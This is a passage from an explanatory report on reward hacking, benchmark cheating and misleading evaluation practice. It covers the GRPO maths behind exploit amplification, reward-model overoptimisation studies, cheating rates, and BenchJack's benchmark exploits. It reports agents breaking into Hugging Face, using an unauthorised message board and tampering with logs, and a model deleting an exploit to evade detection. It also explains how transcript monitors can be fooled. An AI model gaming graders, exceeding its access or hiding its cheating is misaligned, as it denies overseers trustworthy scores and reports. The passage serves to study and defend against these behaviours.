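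Lambert expects developers to write the code for an environment once and use it for both training and evaluation. He points to a public hub run by the company Prime Intellect, which has more than 2,500 environments that double as evaluations. Reusing the code saves work, but tasks that a model has trained on can no longer serve as a held-out set. Using separate tasks doesn't fully solve the problem if they share grading code with the training tasks. If that code has a loophole, training teaches the model to exploit it, which also raises its score on the held-out tasks.

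### One training update

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group. Suppose a model attempts the password-box task four times and only the first attempt passes, so the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. The algorithm does the following:

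1. It computes the mean score, which is 0.25.
2. It computes the standard deviation, $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4} \approx 0.433$.
3. It gives each attempt an advantage, which is the attempt's score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The successful attempt gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failed one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the text of the successful attempt more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

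The advantages add up to zero, so the update depends only on how the attempts compare. In the simplest version, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the successful attempt included a pointless detour, the detour becomes more likely too, and correcting this takes many other attempts. This is one reason the algorithm needs so much data.

If all four attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. For a model that passes with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed result is $1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$. This is 68% at a pass rate of 25%, but only 4% at 1% and 19% at 95%. As the model improves, it therefore learns less from tasks it now passes nearly every time, much as a benchmark saturates, and the lab has to buy harder ones.

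The algorithm gives the same advantage to a correct solution and to a trick that fools the grader. It reinforces tricks most strongly on tasks the model cannot solve. If 15 legitimate attempts fail and a sixteenth passes by exploiting a flaw in the grader, the sixteenth gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$.

Training can quickly make a rare exploit common. Suppose a model tries an exploit in 1% of its attempts, the exploit always passes, and honest attempts pass 25% of the time. In a simplified model of training, each update multiplies the probability of each approach by $e^{0.1A}$, where $A$ is its average advantage, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. After about 30 updates, the model uses the exploit in half of its attempts. Its average score has risen from 26% to 63%, although it is no better at the task.

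### Over-optimising a learned grader

No script can tell whether an answer to a general question is helpful, so developers often train a reward model to judge this. A reward model is a language model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. Its scores are usually somewhat off rather than completely wrong, so training a model to raise its scores may help at first and do harm later.

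In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, this model's higher-scoring answer was labelled the better one. The researchers used up to 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model against one of these proxies and checked the results with the 6-billion-weight model, whose score they treated as the true reward.

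They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite, without any change to the weights. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores update the weights. For both methods, the researchers measured the distance $d$ from the starting model as

$$d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}, \qquad \text{KL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\text{probability of the answer after optimisation}}{\text{probability of the answer before}}\right]$$

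where the average is over answers from the optimised model. For best-of-$n$ selection, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a distance of about 2.4. The true reward, counted from zero at the starting model, followed these two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the gain from optimisation and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors eat into it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The peak for best-of-$n$ selection is where the slope is zero:

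$$R'(d) = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak for best-of-$n$ selection is at $d = 2$:

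| Answers to choose from ($n$) | Distance $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy's score rises in every row of such a table, so a team that saw only that score would not know when to stop. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed that it predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

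Proxies with more weights had a smaller $\beta$, so the model could move further before the true reward fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the true reward, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. The researchers tried only two sizes. They also tried a common precaution, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, which had about the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did not raise the true reward at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

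Simple noise in the proxy, as in the earlier lucky-checkpoint example, only shrinks the expected gain, so it cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

One remedy is to collect new judgements during training and replace the proxy. If each of $k$ proxies covers a distance of $d/k$ and has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the total reward under reinforcement learning is

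$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The extra term $\beta d \log k$ is the benefit of replacing the proxy. The researchers derived this formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the steps become very small.

### What later experiments added

Some newer methods train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. The paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward, and the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse, so long answers cannot be the only cause.

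The 2022 experiments left open how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true gain:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the starting model helps only until $K$ reaches the logarithm of the amount of data. With ten times as many comparisons, best-of-$n$ selection can benefit from at most about ten times as many candidates. The limit has the same form as the $\sqrt{2 \ln k}$ limit for the luckiest of $k$ equally good variants, because both problems involve picking the largest of many normally distributed numbers.

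To test how the peak gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, the researchers used a 70-billion-weight reward model as the true judge and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two formulas apart for that proxy. Under either formula, the return on data diminishes quickly. By the $\sqrt{\log M}$ rule, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the peak gain by a factor of only about 1.4. The pattern held when the researchers randomly reversed a third of the labels.

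Like the 2022 experiments, these used a model in place of human judges. Aouad and colleagues also did not train the language model, but only selected or reweighted answers it had already written. Graders written in code may not produce such smooth curves, because a model can go from having no exploit to getting a perfect score in one step.

### How often models cheat

Reward hacking is easiest to measure in evaluations, where evaluators keep full records of what models do. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, searched its old test logs for reward hacking. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what the evaluator wants to measure and what the task checks, so a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule. They distinguish grader gaming from solution contamination,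 in which the model finds the answer somewhere during the test.

| Benchmark | What models did | Share of logs in which this led to a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking contests) | Found answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
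| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the target without using the flaw | 4.8% |

*Results from Hamin and Edelman, who give them as lower bounds.*

Pooled rates can hide large differences between models. In the third row, all five cases came from one of the five models, OpenAI's o4-mini, which passed 1% of its 498 tasks this way. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer without solving the challenge, and none succeeded. The low rates in the table therefore depend both on how hard the benchmarks were to pass this way and on how the models behaved.

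Models cheat far more often when they have a better opportunity. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploiting flaws in more than 30% of runs. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the rate reached 100% on some research-engineering tasks where the model could see the scoring code. CAISI's *Background* describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, on which a pass is a sign of cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

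These results come mostly from models of 2025 or earlier. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness (METR, 2026). METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*), and about 270 hours if cheating counts as success (The Decoder, *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*).

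The higher figure is mostly extrapolation, since only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer. But the lower figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some tasks without the shortcuts it took. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

Two other cases suggest how much cheating can inflate a score. When the evaluation company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, including many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. CAISI does not specify whether this applies to whole benchmarks or only to the questions with answers online. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the stored history of the code. If it could not have solved any of those tasks itself,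 its score without copying would have been about 61%.

Even a cheating rate of 0.2% matters in training, because a run of 100,000 attempts would give the algorithm 200 cases of successful cheating to reinforce.

### Benchmarks under deliberate attack

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley, built BenchJack to find ways of cheating on benchmarks. A coding agent studies a benchmark's software, looks for flaws and writes an exploit to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit has to run through the official entry point and use only what a tested model could see and do.

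The researchers applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks and found 219 flaws. Its exploits got nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one flaw that affected the whole benchmark could be enough for a nearly perfect score. In one common flaw, the agent and the grader shared an environment, so the agent could change something the grader relied on. In another, the grader accepted results that the agent's code could alter.

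This shows that models can do it but doesn't measure how often they do it unprompted. An ordinary model may never look for such a flaw, and a nearly perfect exploit does not make existing leaderboard scores false. The worst case matters more for training, because once the model finds a successful exploit by chance, the algorithm makes it more frequent.

The team then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round, the original exploits hardly worked, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Two more rounds on those four brought the share below 10% on each, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, which tests website use. Patches kept failing on benchmarks that ran the agent and the grader in the same process, because those benchmarks need to be redesigned.

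A share of zero means only that this attacker found nothing more. The Berkeley team's earlier audit, which Buntz reported in April 2026, got 73% on OSWorld, and BenchJack got more than 90% a month later.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had said the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions.

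About 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, used an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's summary, they developed a cheat that worked across the benchmark within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. Because of the checks against cheating, finding a shortcut was apparently not enough, so the agents targeted the checks as well.

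A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning had rewarded earlier versions of the model for working out what a grader accepts. The incident alone does not establish this, and six days is a short time to study so many agents. METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate how training and deployment produced the motives behind the worst ones. It wants independent researchers to do this work, or at least review it.

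### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to restrict what an agent can reach. According to *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline, and in cybersecurity evaluations it allows only software installation and a list of approved websites. Blocking known bad sites is weaker because, as Lambert notes, agents have found the same material in mirrors and archives. Working offline may make a model look less capable than it is, since people who do this work use the internet. Allowing software installation can leak answers, as when o3 installed a later version of a program to see how somebody else had fixed it.

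Another defence is to run the grader in a separate environment that the agent cannot touch. Even restoring the test files before grading helps. In CAISI's logs, several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified and gained nothing because the system restored the originals. Wang and colleagues showed that restoring listed files is not enough if the agent can add new ones. Separation does not fix a grader that checks the wrong thing. In CVE-Bench, the target did go down, so a grader in another environment would have recorded the same success. Hidden tests with different values can catch code that just repeats expected outputs, but they have to cover the behaviour that matters.

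CAISI also found gaps in its own instructions. It had never told models not to look up Cybench answers, and its CVE-Bench rules did not require models to use the specified flaw. It has rewritten these rules and advises evaluators to enforce every rule they state, since otherwise models that follow the rules score lower than models that break them.

Some cheating is visible only in the transcript. CAISI has several language models read each transcript, along with the intended solution and examples of what does and does not count as cheating. Each reviewer rates from 1 to 10 how confident it is that the model cheated. CAISI reported cases that averaged at least 5, after people had checked the successful ones. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable, but they can still miss cases. Lambert thinks it is expensive to have a second model monitor the first. Wang and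 colleagues argue that such reviewers are easy to fool and find a problem only after it has happened.

Discovering a cheat after the fact is less of a problem in evaluation than in training. An evaluator can mark the attempt as failed and correct the score. When the SWE-bench community learned that models could read stored code history, it could recheck old results because the transcripts were public. In training, the model has already learned from the cheat, and the trainer may have to return to an earlier checkpoint.

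Developers can instead run the reviewer during training and give no reward to attempts that it flags. The reviewer is then part of the grader, so training rewards any cheating that the reviewer misses. A model could get as much reward by hiding its cheating as by solving the task honestly, and models are capable of hiding it. Anthropic documented a case in which its Mythos Preview model deleted an exploit after running it, which Wang and colleagues describe as an attempt to evade detection. A lab that trains against one reviewer therefore needs another check that never affects the reward, such as having people read a random sample of transcripts.

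## Training for the test and choosing what to report

A published score can overstate a model's general ability even if the model never exploits a grader. The developer can raise the score through the choice of training data, the number of variants submitted, the harness or the selection of results to publish. Some of these practices are cheating and others are ordinary engineering.

### Leaked answers

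Even a tiny model can beat the leaders on a benchmark if its training data is contaminated enough. For *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the public test sets of HELM-lite, a ten-part version of Stanford's HELM. One model with only 69 million weights scored 89.7% on the MMLU test questions after training on them, while the leader at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.9%. The small model scored below 3% on the other nine test sets.

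After training on nine of the test sets, the same model beat the best listed model on all nine and scored 0% on the tenth, a multiple-choice test. Random guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model had not even learned to pick one of the options. This was a deliberate worst case, and a lab that accidentally trains on a few answers would see a much smaller effect.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured the effect in real models. The team, at Scale AI, built GSM1k, a new test in the style of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from any language model, aiming for the same number of solution steps as in GSM8K. The team started with 2,108 problems, discarded those on which a second person got a different answer, and kept 1,205 after further checks.

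The comparison is fair only if the two tests are equally hard. When people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication also each did about equally well on both tests.

The worst models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. For a model scoring 80%, the difference between two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could easily produce a drop of 2 points but almost never one of 8. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models learn to solve such problems even if they have seen the test. They point out that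 Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and that Mistral is unlikely to have removed the test problems from the training data for that model alone.

They also checked whether the models with the largest drops assigned unusually high probability to the text of GSM8K, which would suggest memorisation. The link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.36. One of the most overfitted models did not assign the text especially high probability, while the Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, showed hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues therefore think that leaks explain only part of the overfitting. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen checkpoints by their GSM8K score.

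Developers try to prevent leaks by comparing their training data with the test sets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A check like this covers only the new training tasks, and the base model may already have been trained on the test questions. Test questions also appear unmarked in papers and blog posts, where filters can miss them.

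### Gains from random rewards

Contamination can also make a training method look better than it is. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate that followed, random rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

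This is surprising because every attempt is equally likely to receive a random reward, so the updates should cancel out on average. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of a token, keeps the updates from cancelling exactly and reinforces what the model already tends to do. Qwen tends to reason in a style like computer code, which works well on these problems.

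*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gain to contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The paper also reports that the prompt format probably made Qwen's starting score too low, so part of the gain may have come from adapting to the format.

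A third explanation is that strong models gain from almost any training. *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family gain too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which also studies clipping, argues that the training data it used does not overlap with the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. But that would not rule out contamination, since Qwen might still have seen the MATH-500 test problems.

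More recent experiments suggest that contamination is not the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on sequences of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction seems to bring out mathematical behavior the model already has, which some of the random updates then strengthen.

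The question is still open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. But the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest held after Qwen2.5-Math came out. Training with random rewards is a useful control. In the original experiment, only about 8 of the 29 points gained depended on correct rewards, but a team that tested only correct rewards would have attributed all 29 to its grader.

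### Training on the same kind of task

A developer can raise a score without leaked test data by training on tasks that resemble the test. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls this "biased overtraining" and treats it as a form of deception. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, consider the practice legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons.

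They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. From around November 2023, developers began to report practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing the pretraining data by its effect on benchmarks, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. To compare models from before and after that date, the researchers fitted the formula

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

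where $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the compute used for pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, $r$ is the score from guessing and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then applied the remedy that Hardt suggests for the cramming problem and gave every model the same preparation. They trained each model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. Afterwards the newer models no longer had a significant lead on either benchmark. The older models had gained far more from the preparation, presumably because the newer ones had already received similar training.

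Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers gave only some of the older models this preparation, those models gained a lead over the rest about as large as the newer models had. Training both groups on the same data then removed that lead.

The other experiment changed the form of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag normally test which answer a model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. In this form, newer models had no lead over older ones. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models were well ahead. When MMLU was changed to the form without listed options, their lead disappeared. The newer models were probably just better at multiple-choice questions, since memorised answers would not explain this pattern.

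The preparation also changed models' rankings on GSM8K, by 7.7 places on average and by up to 21. The apparent progress since November 2023, measured as the improvement in the best score at each level of compute, shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Newer models still had a practical advantage. Llama 3 8B matched Llama 2 70B, which was trained with similar compute, and its smaller size makes it much cheaper to run.

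Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy, giving every model the same preparation, to what happened after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became normal practice. But preparing every model equally is harder than letting every athlete train at altitude. The evaluator has to pay for the training and find suitable data, which may be scarce or belong to a developer. Outsiders also cannot train a closed model unless its owner allows it.

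### Many private variants

Developers can also improve a score by testing many variants privately and publishing only the best result. The best-known case is from Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies could test many unreleased models there and choose which scores to make public. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would have been about two standard errors too high on average, as the section on noise explains.

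LMArena replied that its policy on private testing was public and that any developer could submit as many models as it liked. It also objected that the paper's simulations treated variants as equally good, when a developer might be finding the variant that people like most. This is a reasonable objection to part of the criticism, because a variant that really is better will keep its lead when new visitors vote. But a company with 27 attempts learns more about what voters like than a company with one, and new votes do not remove that advantage.

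When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on LMArena's leaderboard for Llama 4 Maverick, but the model that had earned that rank was an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd. Luck in choosing among variants could hardly explain a fall of 30 places; the two versions behaved differently. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

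An operator can prevent both problems by testing the exact version the public will use, counting only votes cast after the developer chose it, and publishing how many variants the developer tried.

### Tuning the harness

The choice of harness can change a score by dozens of points. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the model on its benchmark of interactive environments, both released on the same day in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long task.

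The standard harness is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score for that purpose. The 99.9% score can be useful to customers whose products include OpenAI's context management, because they may get results closer to it. Comparing 99.9% with another developer's result from the standard harness would be misleading, because the other developer's model might also improve with tools designed for it.

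Smaller differences of this kind are common. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress:

| What changed | Benchmark | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, for GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | up to 11 points |
| Harness, for Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | up to 15 points |
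| Prompts and settings of the test software | GPQA Diamond | between 74% and 80% |
| Company that runs the model, for GLM-4.6 | GPQA Diamond | from below 40% to about 80% |

The last row partly reflects technical faults, such as cut-off answers and failed requests. These lower a model's score, so a developer that runs its own model carefully but a rival's through an unreliable service will unintentionally make its own model look better.

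Leaving out tasks can also raise a model's score. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of problems with its infrastructure. A model that passes 70% of 477 tasks would score 66.8% on the full set if it failed the other 23.

Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, examined the results tables that four companies published with new models in the same week of September 2026. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the companies reported 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The companies had not run all four models under the same conditions, so these figures do not give a reliable ranking.

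The tables also combined results from different sources. Google and Meta say they took some competitors' scores from public leaderboards or from the competitors themselves. Marie sees nothing wrong with that if the conditions are the same, but a company may tune the setup for its own model and use an older or less favourable result for a rival. Sometimes a company reports a higher score for a rival's model than the rival does. Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reported 75.4% for Opus 5 and Google copied that number, while Meta reported 68.3%.

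The best correction is to run every model in the same neutral harness and, where the budget allows, in its developer's harness as well. A developer should also publish the prompts, tools, time limits and number of attempts. It can check whether it has tuned a harness too closely to one benchmark by running the same harness on different tasks. A better way of storing notes should also help on those tasks, but hints about the original benchmark will not.

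### Choosing which results to publish

Even if every score is accurate, a developer can mislead readers by publishing only the favourable ones. Suppose a model is as good as its rival on 30 benchmarks, and chance alone determines which scores higher on each. The model then has a 98% chance of leading on at least ten. If the differences have a standard error of 2 points, the ten most favourable benchmarks will show an average lead of about 2 points.

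*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in the announcement of only one model. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, and the fifteenth most common in only 16%. A reader comparing two models could often find few scores on the same benchmarks.

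Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills, and xAI at one point put it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader might mistake a programming score for evidence of a broader ability.

Developers built or helped build thirty-six of the benchmarks, then used them to advertise their own models. A developer that does this knows the test better than its rivals do and can choose tasks that suit its model. It may also have created the test because nothing else measured the ability it was working on.

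These figures do not measure how often developers hide bad results. Other developers had little time to adopt the 28.1% of benchmarks published in 2025. Models that handle images or sound also need different tests from models that only write text. Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, not at the longer technical documents where a developer may have published less flattering scores. To measure selection directly, they would have needed a list of all the tests each company ran.

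A company could publish such a list before training ends and then report every result on it. Independent evaluators can help by running the same tests on all models, because developers then can't choose which scores appear.

### Fresh tasks and neighbouring tasks

Targeted training can be legitimate. If users want a model to repair software, training it on software repairs is an obvious way to make it more useful. Practice for a test can also teach a skill that the test measures. Phi-2 had overfitted to GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and scored 6 points lower on the fresh GSM1k problems. It still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model with over 25 times as many weights.

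A benchmark score can rise because the model has learned the skill or because it was trained for the test. To tell which, evaluators can test the model on two other sets of tasks, both before and after the training. One set contains fresh, held-out tasks of the same kind, and the other contains related tasks that need the same ability in a different form.

| Gain on fresh tasks of the same kind | Gain on neighbouring tasks | Likely explanation |
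|---|---|---|
| Small or none | Small or none | The model memorised answers, or the developer tuned it to those test items |
| Similar to the published gain | Small or none | The model learned this kind of task or its format |
| Similar to the published gain | Substantial | The model learned a broader skill |

In the Tülu 3 experiment, the mathematics data helped about as much on related tasks as on MATH, which suggests that the model learned a broader skill. The persona data did not help with new kinds of instruction. It might have helped with new instructions of the old kinds, but the researchers did not test this.

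Gains are more informative here than scores, because the new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones. If training raised the old score by 10 points and the new one by 1, difficulty is less likely to explain the difference between the gains, unless the model is near the top or bottom of the new scale.

The claim determines how far the neighbouring tasks should be from the original. A company that sells a mathematics tutor for schools needs only fresh school problems, but one that presents the same score as evidence of reasoning ability should show gains on other kinds of reasoning. Outsiders usually cannot run this test in full because they lack the checkpoint from before the training. They can compare how several released models do on old and new tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did, but they learn less about what caused a gap.

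### Public, private and refreshed test sets

The need for fresh tasks is a reason to keep test sets private. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring rules private, but publishing its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The College Board already does this with the SAT, the American university admission test. It keeps current questions secret but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

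| Type of test set | Example | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | HELM | Anyone can repeat the test and look for errors | Anyone can train on the answers |
| Private | Scale AI's SEAL | Developers cannot easily train on the questions | Outsiders have to trust the owner |
| Refreshed | Chatbot Arena | New questions keep arriving | Results from different dates are harder to compare |

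Public questions let outsiders find mistakes. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers, according to Baack and colleagues. The audits of SWE-bench described in the next section also depended on access to the tasks. The owner of a private test has to find such errors alone or let auditors see the questions.

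A benchmark is harder to trust if its owner has a stake in the results. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that ranks developers may also sell them consulting. The Decoder reports that OpenAI secretly funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. A neutral owner reduces this problem. The American standards institute NIST tests face recognition software on images that it often keeps secret even after the evaluation, and it publishes detailed reports.

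Private questions are also not entirely private, because testing a closed model normally means sending every question to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on such data, but they kept a few extra problems out of GSM1k in case it leaked. They also promised to release the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. Such a promise lets outsiders check the questions eventually, when the test is less useful.

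Refreshing a test with new questions avoids much of the leakage. Truong and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming contest problems and none of ten recent ones. But new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the operator must rerun older models to tell whether a new model is better. That costs money and becomes impossible once a developer withdraws a model.

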